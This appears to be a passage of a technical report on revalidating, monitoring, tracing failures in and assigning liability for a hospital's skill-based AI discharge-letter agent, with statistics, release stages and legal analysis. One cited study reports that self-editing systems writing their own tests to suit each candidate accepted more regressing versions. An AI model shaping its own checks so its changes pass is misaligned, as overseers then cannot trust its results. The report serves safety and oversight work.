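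The standard does not say how many tests to repeat, and a new edition may not appear until 2029, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers. In ordinary software, developers can often trace which functions call the code they changed. They can't do this for a sentence in a SKILL.md file, so the hospital needs another way to judge what a change to that sentence affects.

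### How much a small edit can change

The best evidence on ordinary skill updates comes from an October 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, who rebuilt the histories of 3,159 public skills with at least two versions. In 2,608 of these, the first and last versions differed. The typical skill had grown by only 18 words, but 55% of these revisions added or removed a rule or a step in a procedure.

To measure the effect of such edits, the researchers selected revisions that added a rule naming a specific command or file. For each, they wrote a request to which the rule applied and gave it to 16 models with either the old or the new version of the skill. The share of answers that complied with the rule rose from about 25% with the old version to 66% with the new one. In one project, adding a rule to run a checking command raised compliance from 7% to 99%.

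In a further test on four of the models, adding only the line with the rule produced about two thirds of the full effect. Adding unrelated text of the same length as the revision had no detectable effect. Deleting a rule reduced compliance by 27 to 33 percentage points on the eight models tested. A hospital that exempted updates of fewer than 20 words from revalidation would therefore miss many of the important ones.

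The new rule had less effect when agents had to decide for themselves whether to open the skill. Across 80 tasks, having the whole skill in context from the start increased how often four agents took the required action by 23 percentage points. When the agents initially saw only the skill's name and description, the gain was 12 points, or about half. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its full gain of 19 points, while the other three agents kept about 38% of theirs. So if a vendor corrects a dangerous rule, the hospital should test the correction with the agent loading skills as it does on the wards, because pasting the new text into the prompt could make the correction look about twice as effective as it is.

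These were coding agents, mostly running on fairly small models with extended reasoning turned off. The researchers could only study rules that a program could check by searching for a command or file name. This left out many prohibitions and conditional rules, such as "give no dose if the weight is missing," which are the kinds of rules a dosing skill contains. Most everyday requests don't need any given rule. The researchers estimate that about a quarter of later work on the relevant files needed a given rule. That lowers the average effect of an update, but a patient whose case needs the rule still gets the full benefit or harm.

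In one study, when a revision changed only explanations or examples, compliance with an existing rule changed by 1.7 percentage points on average. This is a reason to test such edits less heavily, but not to skip the tests, because the study covered only four small models and checked one rule at a time.

Staff can't always tell from authors' notes which kind of edit they have. Authors named a model version in only 0.4% of their notes on skill revisions, even though they may have tuned the wording for one. They also changed their own agent's configuration files in 23.0% of skill revisions, compared with 18.5% of comparable updates. The hospital receives the skill's folder but not those files, so the new version could rely on an instruction that the hospital's agent doesn't have.

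### Updates that break something else

An update can fix the intended problem but damage something that already worked. *Agent Skills Under Change* (Yuan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents LifecycleSkillBench, a benchmark designed to detect this. Each change in the benchmark has affected tasks, which the agent must now do differently, and protected tasks, which it must still do as before. If a guideline lowers the dose of one blood thinner, the affected tasks are discharges of patients who take it, and the protected tasks include discharges of patients on other medicines.

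An update succeeds only if it meets four conditions, each scored 1 or 0:

J = R × K × B × X

R is 1 if every affected task now works, and K is 1 if every protected task still works. B is 1 if the agent obeys all the rules that apply, and X is 1 if it produces every required output. If an update corrects the blood thinner's dose for every patient but breaks one other patient's letter, K is 0 and so J is 0. A test that never finishes also counts as a failure. The scoring is this strict because an average could hide a broken task among many successful ones.

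In one experiment, a model maintained a set of skills through four sequences of 16 changes. When it rewrote everything at each step, the result was correct at 56 of the 64 steps. All eight failures came from a single error, which appeared at step 8 of one sequence and lasted until step 15. The error also got into a checkpoint, a saved version meant for recovery if something went wrong. A method that made small edits, checked and repaired them, and restored saved versions directly was correct at all 64 steps.

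Four sequences are too few to estimate how often this happens. The experiment also checked only whether the stored skill text was correct, not whether an agent could complete whole tasks with it, and an ordinary program could have worked out every correct answer. The experiment still shows why the hospital's backup should be the last version that passed its tests, which may not be the most recent version.

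Protected tasks have also exposed problems in a more realistic setting. *FINSKILLOPS* (Ma, Tai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about company filings and proposes new skills when it makes mistakes. Over 12 rounds, it proposed 33 skills and accepted six. Five of the rejected skills broke answers in a protected set of 120 questions. One of these five helped with complicated questions but made the system split simple ones into unnecessary steps. A hospital that tested a similar skill only on complicated cases would miss this problem and accept the skill.

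In *Self-Regression-Test*, Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026) attached eight tests to each skill, based on the skill's past successes and failures. By default, the system renews these tests only every 50 rounds. Some tests check the final answer, and others check how the agent reached it, since an agent can give the right dose in an easy case without opening the kidney-function skill. The system adopts a new version of a skill only if it passes every test. Otherwise, the system rejects the new version or tries up to three repairs.

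The researchers tried this with four systems that rewrite their own skills, on three benchmarks. The tests raised final accuracy on old tasks by 8.3 to 11.4 percentage points but lowered accuracy on new tasks by 0.8 to 1.5 points. In the worst case, accuracy on old tasks fell by 18.7 points over 1,000 rounds without the tests, and still fell by 7.3 points with them.

When the tests stayed the same during repairs, 9% of the repaired versions that the system accepted did worse on old tasks, compared with 24% when the system wrote new tests to suit each candidate. The hospital should likewise not let whoever writes an update choose the cases that test it.

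In a separate check of 600 edits, half of them deliberately harmful, the tests missed 11% of the harmful edits and blocked 8% of the others. If ten of the hospital's 48 updates a year were harmful, the tests would miss about one at that rate. The tests did much worse on tasks with irreversible actions, but this matters less for an agent that can only save drafts.

Feng and colleagues checked for regressions by running the old and new versions three times each on the same household tasks. They defined a stable regression as a task that succeeded in all three old runs and failed in all three new ones. None of the 27 accepted edits to specialised skills caused one, though eight led to at least one new failure on a previously reliable task. After seven accepted edits to a skill that every task used, success fell in only two of 42 comparisons across task types, by one task each time.

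These results offer limited reassurance because the system had already rejected edits that caused too many stable regressions, so few could remain. Three runs can also miss a large regression. If an edit cut the success rate on a task from 100% to 50%, there would be only a 12.5% chance (0.5³) that all three new runs failed, so the audit would usually record no stable regression. The eight edits with new failures might be harmless, since a task that succeeds 95% of the time has a 14% chance of failing at least once in three runs. The hospital needs more runs to tell harmful edits from harmless ones.

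### Tracing what a change affects

Change impact analysis is the work of tracing a change to everything it might affect, so that staff can leave the rest alone. Yuan and colleagues do this with a list of declared dependencies, D. An arrow from *u* to *v* means that anyone who edits *u* must check *v*. For a set of edited items C, the items to check are:

Closure(C) = C ∪ {*v* : some *u* in C leads to *v* by following arrows in D}

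Suppose the hospital has declared these arrows for the discharge agent:

- approved medicines → allergies, drug interactions and dosing
- drug interactions → dosing
- kidney function → dosing
- dosing → discharge letter

If the university updates the kidney-function skill, staff follow the arrows to the dosing skill and then to the discharge-letter skill, so they have three skills to check. If somebody edits the approved-medicines skill, they have five to check. If the discharge-letter skill changes, they check only that skill.

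A dependency check takes little compute and can remove many bad updates before the more demanding tests. In one of Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the check caught 12 of the 15 faulty candidate updates, and running the tasks caught the other three. The check reduced the number of test runs from 32 to 8 without changing any decision.

But the formula can only follow arrows that somebody has drawn, and the twelve skills can affect each other without one because they share the model's context. If the discharge-letter skill's new description includes the phrase "a complete check of the patient's medicines," the model may stop using the drug-interaction skill. No arrow connects the two, so the closure would not include the drug-interaction skill.

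Yi and colleagues measured a similar problem by simultaneously editing two skills that shared a component, such as a helper program. The skills' own tests missed some of the resulting failures. An extra test of the shared component caught 71% of these missed failures when two skills shared a helper, but only 52% in groups of five skills connected in different ways.

The hospital could add the shared context to the diagram, with an arrow from every skill's text to the context and another from the context back to every skill. The formula would then be correct, but staff would have to check all twelve skills after any edit to the text. So impact analysis can safely narrow the tests for scripts that the harness isolates. For written instructions, it is better used to predict where a problem is most likely, and staff still need to test the complete agent.

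### Full retest or impact-based retest?

At 299 runs per pair, a full retest of all 66 pairs of the twelve skills takes 19,734 runs. Updating one skill directly affects only its pairs with the other eleven, so an impact-based retest takes 11 × 299 = 3,289 runs. A new host model affects all 66 pairs, so it requires the full retest.

With 48 skill updates a year, the impact-based approach would take 157,872 runs instead of 947,232. Runs in Yan and colleagues' experiments with programming skills cost about 87 cents on average. At that rate, the impact-based approach would cost roughly $138,000 a year instead of $826,000.

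Retesting only the pairs that include the updated skill assumes that the other 55 pairs behave as they did before. Each of those pairs now shares a context with the updated skill, so its behavior could change if a fault appears only when three skills are combined. An impact-based retest should therefore always include some tests with all twelve skills available.

A template procedure from OpenRegulatory, which supplies documents for medical software companies, allows staff to discuss a batch of changes in one session, but testing a batch together would save the hospital little work. Updating four skills at once affects 38 pairs and requires 11,362 runs, compared with 13,156 for four separate updates. If the batch fails, staff also have to find out which update was responsible. These are good reasons to keep the rule in the discharge agent's change-control plan that requires one change at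 a time.

### Comparing the old version with the new

A paired comparison tests whether the new version is worse than the one in use. Staff run both versions on the same patients and count how many drafts got worse and how many got better. Using the same patients removes much of the noise, because a difficult patient is difficult for both versions.

Finding no significant difference is not enough to accept an update, since a small test might miss a large difference. When Wang and colleagues had people judge Claude Sonnet 4.5's work with the old and new skills, they had 72 usable pairs. They calculate that this gave them only about a 50% chance of detecting a 13-percentage-point difference, and that they would have needed about 125 pairs for an 80% chance.

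The hospital should instead set a non-inferiority margin, the largest increase in failures it would accept. The new version passes if the upper 95% confidence limit on the increase is below the margin. If the versions are really equally good, the number of patients needed for an 80% chance of passing is approximately:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × D ÷ M² ≈ 6.18 × D ÷ M²

D is the share of patients for whom one version passes and the other fails, and M is the margin. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the 95% confidence level and the 80% chance of passing. If the results differ for 4% of patients, the hospital needs:

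| Margin | Patients | Runs for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 619 | 1,238 |
| 1 percentage point | 2,474 | 4,948 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 9,893 | 19,786 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many patients. With only its 200 past patients, the hospital could not test for a margin much below 3.5 points. It would need about two weeks of new discharges, at 40 a day, to reach 619 patients.

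Staff can estimate D by running the old version twice on the same patients. If the two runs give different results for 4% of patients, a new version will probably differ from the old one at least that often.

The margin should depend on how much the failure could harm patients. Wang and colleagues used a margin of 8 percentage points for the explanation-only edits, which may be fine for coding rules. In a hospital with 40 discharges a day, it would allow up to three more faulty drafts every day, and even a 2-point margin would allow almost one. That might be acceptable if the error is a missing blood test date, which staff are likely to notice, but not if it is a doubled dose of a blood thinner. The hospital should accept no new serious errors, and it should test the dose calculation separately with a program that covers every combination of inputs.

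Each method answers a different question:

| Method | Runs after an update to the letter skill | Runs after a new host model | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retest of all pairs | 19,734 | 19,734 | Faults that need three or more skills |
| Impact-based retest | 3,289 | 19,734 | Those faults, and effects on pairs the update did not seem to touch |
| Paired comparison with a 2-point margin | 1,238 | About 3,100, if results differ for 10% of patients | Faults that both versions share, and rare errors |

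For most updates to a skill's text, a paired comparison of the complete agent is the best starting point. The hospital can then add strict tests for any of its six high-risk pairs that the update touches, at 2,995 runs each. The letter skill belongs to one of these pairs, so an update takes 1,238 runs for the comparison and 2,995 for the strict test, or 4,233 in total. The dosing skill belongs to four, so its total is 13,218, though isolating its script would make much of that testing unnecessary. A new host model justifies a full retest as well as a paired comparison. Staff have to do the comparison before the supplier retires the old model.

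### Accept, restrict, retest or reject

The hospital could handle every proposed change in the same way:

1. Compare the hashes and list what has changed. If nobody can tell what changed, keep the pinned version.
2. Use the table of triggers and the declared dependencies to list the evidence in doubt.
3. Do the cheap checks first. These cover the contracts between skills, the permissions, the security review, and the scripts' results for every combination of inputs.
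4. Choose the affected and protected cases, the margin and the number of patients before running the agent.
5. Run the old and new versions on the same patients with all twelve skills available, and add any pair tests that the change calls for. Compare the new version with the one the FDA cleared as well.
6. Have a pharmacist read every draft that got worse, and then decide.

Reviewers should see the test results as well as the edit. In Yi and colleagues' study, 18 software engineering students judged whether updates were safe to accept. They were right 54.8% of the time when they saw only the changed text, and 84.6% when they also saw the tests.

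| Decision | When to choose it |
|---|---|
| Accept | The affected cases work, the protected cases still work, there are no new serious errors, and any increase in minor failures is below the margin. |
| Restrict | The update passes except for a group of patients that the harness can reliably identify, such as those on liquid medicines. Pharmacists handle that group themselves. |
| Retest | Staff find a fault in the test, or the result is inconclusive and they planned a second round in advance. |
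| Reject | The update causes a new serious error, breaks a protected case or a contract, or fails to fix the affected cases. |

If no second round of testing was planned, an inconclusive result should count as a failure, so that staff cannot keep adding patients until the update passes by chance.

Suppose staff test a new version of the discharge-letter skill on 619 patients. Fourteen drafts get worse and ten get better, a net increase in failures of 0.65 percentage points. The upper confidence limit is 0.65 + 1.645 × 0.79 ≈ 1.95 points, which is just inside the 2-point margin. If fifteen had got worse and nine better, the limit would have been about 2.3 points and the result would have been inconclusive.

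The pharmacist then reads the fourteen draft letters. Thirteen have small faults, but one leaves out the instruction to stop a blood thinner after three months. Staff run the old version on that patient's case another 20 times. If it sometimes makes the same mistake, the fault is not new, and the hospital has a more urgent problem with the agent already in use on its wards. If the old version always includes the instruction, the hospital rejects the update, even though it passed on average, and adds the case to the protected cases for the next version.

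## Monitoring the deployed agent and tracing failures

A comparison on 619 patients would probably miss an error that occurs once in 2,000 discharges, so the hospital has to keep looking for failures after deploying the agent. Releasing the agent in stages limits the harm from failures, and good records help staff find their causes.

### Releasing the agent in stages

For the Clinical Harness, their proposed system for controlling medical skills, Xu and colleagues recommend four phases:

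1. Developers validate each skill separately.
2. The system runs silently on real cases. Clinicians do not see its proposals, so it cannot affect care. Staff record which skills it would have used, which safety checks went off and how often it disagreed with the clinicians.
3. Clinicians use the system in a study and keep the final say. Researchers measure safety, workload and overrides as well as accuracy.
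4. After release, staff watch for declining performance, worse results in some groups of patients, repeated overrides and harm.

Each move to the next phase requires acceptance criteria set in advance, named clinical and technical owners, a rollback procedure and a list of unresolved risks.

Silent running tests the agent on the hospital's real mix of patients, but it can't show whether staff will check drafts carefully once they start relying on them. When the agent and the pharmacist disagree, the agent may still be right, so a second pharmacist should judge each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the agent.

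Utah is loosening its oversight of AI prescribing in a similar way. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot in which Nolla Health's system prescribes topical acne treatments for adults. An earlier pilot lets the company Doctronic renew prescriptions under terms set out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026).

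| | Nolla Health | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each prescription before release | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| A physician reviews prescriptions afterwards | A stage of 500 patients, with daily reviews | Next 1,000 patients, every renewal |
| A physician reviews a sample | Weekly | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Highest likely rate of serious errors if the first stage has none | About 3% | About 1.2% |

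The last row uses the same statistical rule as the hospital's test on 200 past patients. A 3% limit may be good enough for acne creams from a preapproved list, but it may be too high for apixaban, a blood thinner on Doctronic's list.

Patient numbers alone are therefore a weak reason to loosen oversight. Doctronic's agreement also names measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI and how often pharmacists request human review, but its list of benchmarks doesn't include passing scores. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns. State officials replied that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before it moves on, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*.

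After about three months, the pilot was still in its first phase and the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that Doctronic rates each disagreement between its system and a clinician by risk, and that none had been rated above "minor-to-moderate." The hospital should also rate disagreements by risk, because an agreement rate alone doesn't show how serious they are. Nolla, for example, says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, but the other 4% could be trivial or dangerous.

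Suppose the hospital now discharges 50 people a day, up from 40 when it planned the agent. Its release plan might look like this:

| Stage | What happens | What permits the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running, 1,500 discharges | Staff work as usual, and the drafts go only to the log. | No draft that passes the harness's checks contains a serious dose error. At least 99% of log entries are complete. |
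| Supervised use, 3,000 discharges | A doctor and a pharmacist check every draft. A second pharmacist rechecks every discharge within a day. | No serious error reaches a patient. Staff catch at least 90% of errors planted in practice cases. |
| Sampled review | The doctor and pharmacist still check every draft. The second pharmacist rechecks 10% of discharges. | This is the last stage. A serious error sends the agent back to supervised use. |

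The first two stages take 30 and 60 days. If no serious errors occur, they would support upper limits of about 0.2% and 0.1% on the serious error rate. The hospital should freeze the configuration during each stage.

### What each log entry must hold

A useful log entry lets staff reconstruct a decision months later. Consider the 82-year-old woman whose skills used different kidney formulas, and suppose the hospital had released the agent without a check on the formula. The entry for her discharge might read:

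| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | A hash covering every pinned part, and the host model's dated version |
| Inputs | Age 82, weight 45 kg, height 150 cm, creatinine 1.1 mg/dL yesterday, takes dabigatran |
| Skills offered | All twelve |
| Skills loaded | Seven, with the time and order |
| Skills followed | The kidney and dosing scripts ran. The draft includes a severity rating for each drug interaction. |
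| Values passed | Kidney function to dosing: 40 mL/min, CKD-EPI 2021, adjusted to the patient's size |
| Harness checks | Unit and test date passed |
| Proposed dose | Dabigatran 150 mg twice a day |
| Clinician action | The doctor and pharmacist both accepted the dose unchanged. |
| Outcome | The second pharmacist found the doubled dose the next day. |

Staff need separate records of which skills the agent was offered, which it loaded and which it followed, because failures at each stage need different remedies. If the agent never loaded a skill, the skill's description may need rewriting, but that won't help if the agent loaded the skill and ignored a rule in it. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) points out that agents sometimes apply sound guidance mechanically or miss one of its conditions.

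An agent can open the right skill and still fail. *Learning by Doing* (2026) compared agents with and without skills in nine test conditions on the EnterpriseOps-Gym benchmark. Agents given skills opened at least one in at least 93% of runs. Skills helped on 73 to 94 tasks in each condition and hurt on 14 to 32. In three to nine of the tasks where skills hurt, the agent had read the skill written for that task.

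The hardest thing to record is whether the agent followed a skill. The harness can record which files the model opens and which scripts it runs, but not whether the model followed a particular instruction. To check this, staff can look for the same telltale details they used to test overlapping skills, such as the severity ratings in the table.

Xu and colleagues suggest recording a hash of the input data. A hash can show that nobody has altered the data, but staff cannot recreate the data from it. The patient's record may have changed by the time they investigate, so the log also needs a copy of what the agent read. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend logs that reveal tampering, with private details removed where necessary. Staff could not replay this patient's case without her age and weight, so the hospital should keep those details and restrict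 who can open the full entry.

### Turning assumptions into run-time checks

The safety case rests on assumptions that could become false on any day. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose linking these assumptions to checks that run while the system works:

1. Engineers write the condition to check, with an identifier, next to the goal that depends on it.
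2. Software tests the condition during operation.
3. If the condition fails, the software marks the goal as reopened and attaches the log.
4. Staff classify the affected goals as valid, invalid or uncertain. They decide which evidence to renew first by considering its cost and how critical the goal is to safety.

The example in the paper is a robot that inspects a nuclear storage site. It slows down when radiation passes one limit and stops when it passes a higher one. The hospital could also match its response to the danger:

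| Assumption | Check | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is the one the hospital assessed. | The harness compares the hashes at startup. | The agent does not start. |
| The patient is within the intended use. | The harness checks age, ward, pregnancy and chemotherapy. | Staff prepare the discharge without the agent. |
| The kidney estimate uses the Cockcroft-Gault formula. | The harness repeats the calculation. | The harness blocks the draft. |
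| The patient's kidney function is steady. | The harness compares recent creatinine results, and the doctor confirms. | A pharmacist sets the doses. |
| The agent opens the letter skill in at least 99% of discharges. | Staff count the misses in every 500 discharges. | Staff investigate while the agent keeps running. |
| Staff catch most of the remaining errors. | Staff review practice cases with planted errors every three months. | The second pharmacist rechecks every discharge again. |

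The fifth check needs an alarm level. If the agent opens the letter skill 99% of the time, staff should expect about five misses in a batch of 500 discharges. An alarm set at 12 misses would go off by chance in about 0.5% of such batches. If the rate fell to 97%, the alarm would go off about four times in five. A lower alarm level would catch the decline sooner but waste more of the staff's time on false alarms.

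There is little evidence yet that the proposal works in practice. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that updates the safety argument when verification results change before release, not the run-time checks. The approach also covers only assumptions that somebody has written down. If the hospital had not specified a kidney formula, no check would have caught the use of the wrong one.

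### How long a rare failure stays hidden

Suppose an update makes two skills propose a wrong dose in one discharge in 500. The comparison on 619 patients had about a 29% chance of including no such case (0.998⁶¹⁹ ≈ 0.29), so the update could have passed. Because the wrong doses look plausible, the doctor and pharmacist notice only three in four, and a wrong dose reaches the patient in one discharge in 2,000.

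If one discharge in 2,000 has a wrong dose and there are 50 discharges a day, the first error is expected after 2,000 ÷ 50 = 40 days. If the second pharmacist rechecks a random 10% of discharges, that review is expected to take 400 days to catch an error, and by then about ten patients will have gone home with a wrong dose.

These figures are averages. There is a 37% chance that no wrong dose reaches a patient in the first 40 days, so a month without one is weak evidence of safety. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one wrong dose, the hospital would have to run the 10% review for about 1,200 days, or more than three years, even if the second pharmacist recognises every error on sight.

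Frequent updates make the problem worse. With 48 updates a year, each configuration lasts about a week and handles 380 discharges. In that time, a failure at this rate has about a 17% chance of reaching at least one patient, and the 10% review has about a 2% chance of catching one.

The hospital can find the failure much sooner without hiring more pharmacists. Staff correct one of these wrong doses about every 13 days, long before the random review is likely to find one that they missed. Each correction might look like an ordinary slip, so somebody should read all the corrections together every week and look for repeats.

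Choosing which discharges to recheck also helps. Suppose a tenth of patients, such as those with weak kidneys who take blood thinners, account for 80% of the failures. Each day, the second pharmacist could recheck four of these patients and one of the others, chosen at random. The expected wait would then fall from 400 days to about 62, still with five rechecks a day. The random check is worth keeping because the hospital may be wrong about who is at risk.

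### Tracing a failure to a skill

Suppose a discharge letter leaves out the instruction to stop a blood thinner after three months. Staff can look for the cause in four steps:

1. Replay the case about 20 times with the logged configuration and inputs, away from real patients, to see how often the error returns.
2. Remove one skill at a time and replay the case again.
3. Restore all twelve skills, then return each recently updated skill to its previous version, one at a time.
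4. Test the suspected skills together without the others. If no single change made a difference, remove skills in pairs.

The second and third steps give different information. Removing a skill also removes its description and any values it supplies, which can disrupt the whole task. Reverting a skill to an earlier version keeps it available to the agent and can show which update introduced the error.

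The agent's behavior varies between runs, so one clean run after removing a skill proves little about whether that skill caused the omission. If the omission returns in 30% of replays, a single run after removing an unrelated skill has a 70% chance of being clean. Nine clean runs in a row would happen by chance only 4% of the time (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). But staff are testing twelve skills, and if only one matters, nine runs per skill still leave a 36% chance that at least one of the other eleven will also seem responsible. Using 16 runs per skill, or 192 in total, reduces that chance to below 4%, though a rarer error would need many more runs.

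Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, used a similar method on a large scale. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 on two benchmarks, mostly of programming tasks, and kept everything fixed except the skill. When a run with a skill failed and a run with no skill or a similar skill passed, they examined the skill as a possible cause. They started with 315 possible failures and removed duplicates, weak evidence and cases in which the test itself was probably wrong. They attributed the remaining 125 to the skill:

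| How the skill caused the failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent got a required part of the task wrong. | 46 |
| The agent left out a required part. | 36 |
| The agent put the result in the wrong place. | 24 |
| The agent relied on software or settings that did not match the test's. | 13 |
| The agent got lost in unnecessary steps. | 4 |
| The skill did not apply to the task. | 2 |

In one case, the task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP. With the skill, the agent calculated a ratio instead of a percentage, so every value was 100 times too small. The same kind of mistake could happen with a dose in a hospital. Only two failures came from skills that clearly did not apply, so investigators shouldn't rule out a skill as the cause just because it suits the task. In another 182 cases, the agent succeeded with the skill but used much more time or text, usually because the skill led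 to extra work such as repeated checking.

These counts are less certain than they look because Dong and colleagues compared single runs. If an agent passes a task 80% of the time with or without a skill, there is a 16% chance that the run with the skill fails and the run without it passes (0.2 × 0.8). Manual review removed doubtful cases, but it cannot replace repeated runs. Each comparison also changed the skill setup as a whole, so the researchers could not tell whether two skills together caused a failure.

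Their tool, SkillTriage, uses GPT-5.5 to explain failures that people have already traced to a skill. It chose the same detailed cause as the researchers in 111 of the 125 cases. This could save the hospital some reading, but staff would still have to confirm that a skill was responsible.

The kidney mismatch shows the limits of removing one skill at a time:

| Skills available | Result | Wrong dose? |
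|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 150 mg twice a day | Yes |
| All except kidney function | No dose, because the dosing script has no estimate | No |
| All except dosing | No dose, so the pharmacist sets it | No |
| Only kidney function and dosing | 150 mg twice a day | Yes |
| All twelve, with a Cockcroft-Gault script for kidney function | 75 mg twice a day | No |
| All twelve, with a dosing script that rejects other formulas | No dose, and the draft stops | No |

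An investigator who removes only the kidney-function skill would blame the university, and one who removes only the dosing skill would blame the vendor. Each test shows that the error occurs only when that skill is present, but not that the skill is defective. Repairing either skill also prevents the error, so a successful repair doesn't show which one is at fault.

To find the defect, staff have to compare the logged values with the written contract. If the contract required the Cockcroft-Gault formula, the kidney-function skill broke it. But the hospital's original contract did not name a formula, so both skills complied and the defect was in the contract. Finding the defect does not determine who is legally at fault.

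The opposite problem occurs when two skills can each cause the same error. If the discharge-letter and approved-medicines skills both include an instruction to keep the list short, removing only one may leave the omission in place, so staff would have to remove both. Testing all 66 pairs at 16 runs each takes 1,056 runs, so they should start with the pairs they suspect from the log. If the error remains with no skills loaded, the likely cause is the host model, the harness or the patient's record.

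### Rollback and patients already affected

Staff shouldn't wait for the investigation to finish before they protect patients. The hospital could adopt these rules:

1. Any doctor or pharmacist may stop the agent immediately. Only the chief pharmacist and clinical safety officer together may restart it.
2. Staff save the failing configuration and its logs before they change anything.
3. They cancel every unsigned draft that the failing configuration produced.
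4. They return to the last complete configuration that passed its tests.
5. If that configuration has the same fault, or contains an outdated dosing rule, pharmacists take over the affected work.
6. Staff search for every patient whom the fault may have affected, including those who have not complained.

The fourth rule calls for a complete configuration because reverting one skill can create a combination that nobody has tested. Suppose the hospital tested version 1 of the kidney-function skill with version 1 of the dosing skill, then updated both. Reverting only the kidney-function skill would pair its version 1 with version 2 of the dosing skill.

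Qi and colleagues list rollback, the ability to undo an agent's actions, among the safeguards an agent needs. Software can delete a saved draft, but it cannot undo the effects on a patient of taking the wrong dose for a month. If the hospital finds a fault after 400 days, it has 20,000 discharges to search. If the fault is a calculation error, a program can recalculate every dose from the logged inputs, but if it is a missing instruction, pharmacists may have to read the letters of everyone who takes the medicine.

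Staff should first contact patients who are still taking a dangerous dose. For dabigatran, a clinician should phone the patient the same day, arrange the correct prescription and decide whether the patient needs an examination or blood tests. A letter that just says "stop taking this medicine" could cause a stroke, because a patient who suddenly stops a blood thinner is left unprotected. The clinician should also tell the patient's family doctor and pharmacy, and explain the mistake to the patient even if it caused no harm.

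The hospital should also tell both skills' developers, since other hospitals may use the same pair. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to tell the state about any harmful outcome of a renewal that it learns of. Developers of free skills usually have no such arrangement, so the hospital may need to warn other users itself.

Once a repair has passed revalidation, the agent should return to supervised use, with the second pharmacist rechecking every discharge for the next 3,000.

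## Assigning responsibility when skills interact to cause harm

After staff trace a wrong dose to two skills, the injured patient still needs to know who must pay compensation, and somebody has to fix the fault for every other user. So far in this report, the hospital has assembled its own agent. To separate the roles, suppose instead that a company, the integrator, assembles the discharge agent and sells it to hospitals.

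### What each party can know, test and change

| Party | Can know | Can test | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill author | How the skill should work and which sources it uses | The skill alone, on the author's own model | The skill |
| Registry | Who uploaded a skill, its versions and any complaints | Obvious security flaws | Whether the skill stays listed, and what warnings it carries |
| Model developer | How the model behaves in general, and when it will retire | The model on common tasks | The model, for every user at once |
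| Integrator | The exact configuration and the contracts between skills | The complete agent | Everything except the host model |
| Hospital | Its patients, staff and laboratory methods | The agent on its own wards | Who uses the agent, and for which patients |
| Clinician | The patient in front of them | One draft at a time | That draft |

Only the integrator can run all twelve skills together before release. The developer of the kidney-function skill cannot know which other skills somebody will install with it.

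The clinician is the last person who can stop an error but knows the least about how it arose. The discharge agent is closest to the middle of the three levels of autonomy in the survey by Zhu and colleagues. At that level, the agent does several steps itself, and a clinician reviews the output and can override it. Being able to override a dose helps little if the draft shows a kidney value of 40 without naming the formula used to calculate it.

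### When every skill matches its description

It is hard to say who was at fault for the kidney mismatch, because both skills worked as described and fixing either one would have prevented the doubled dose of dabigatran.

To win an ordinary negligence claim, the patient has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care, but each party has a reply that may be partly true. The university can say its estimate was accurate, and the vendor can say its rule matched the drug's labeling. The company can say it relied on both descriptions, and the doctor can say the dose looked plausible.

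Product liability law avoids much of this argument because the test is whether the whole product was as safe as people are entitled to expect. An agent that doubles the dose of a blood thinner probably fails that test, even if nobody can identify a faulty part. A claim against the company is therefore much easier than one against either author.

### The device maker's responsibility for components

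In the United States, the FDA's quality rules put the main duties on the maker of the finished device, which must choose its suppliers according to the risk and check what they provide. Since February 2026, these rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality standard for device makers. The rules count software as a component, and the FDA encourages component makers to follow them but does not require it.

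The company has the same duties for a free component as for one it buys. FDA guidance on off-the-shelf software states that a device maker gives up control over how such software develops but remains responsible for the device's continued safety. If the vendor's dosing skill is a finished device in its own right, the vendor also has a manufacturer's duties. Compensation for harm is mostly a matter of state law, and American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

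The EU's Medical Devices Regulation also requires the manufacturer to select and control its suppliers, and to have enough financial cover for possible claims. Anyone who changes a device already on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A hospital that makes a device only for its own patients can be exempt from some of the rules, but it must still meet the general safety requirements and justify not using an equivalent product from the market.

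### Suppliers and modifiers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the "provider", usually the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name. Lawmakers have now adopted the delay for AI in medical devices that the Commission proposed in 2025. The law firm Taylor Wessing says the new start date is August 2, 2028.

Article 25 explains when someone else becomes the provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, has the current wording. A hospital, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

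- puts its own name or trademark on the system
- makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a lower-risk system so that it becomes high-risk

The last rule could apply to a hospital that buys a letter-writing agent and adds a dosing skill, because AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs assessment by a notified body.

The original provider then has to help the new one. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists what this help can include: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This would be very useful to a hospital. However, the duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, and one sentence in the terms of use may be enough to do that.

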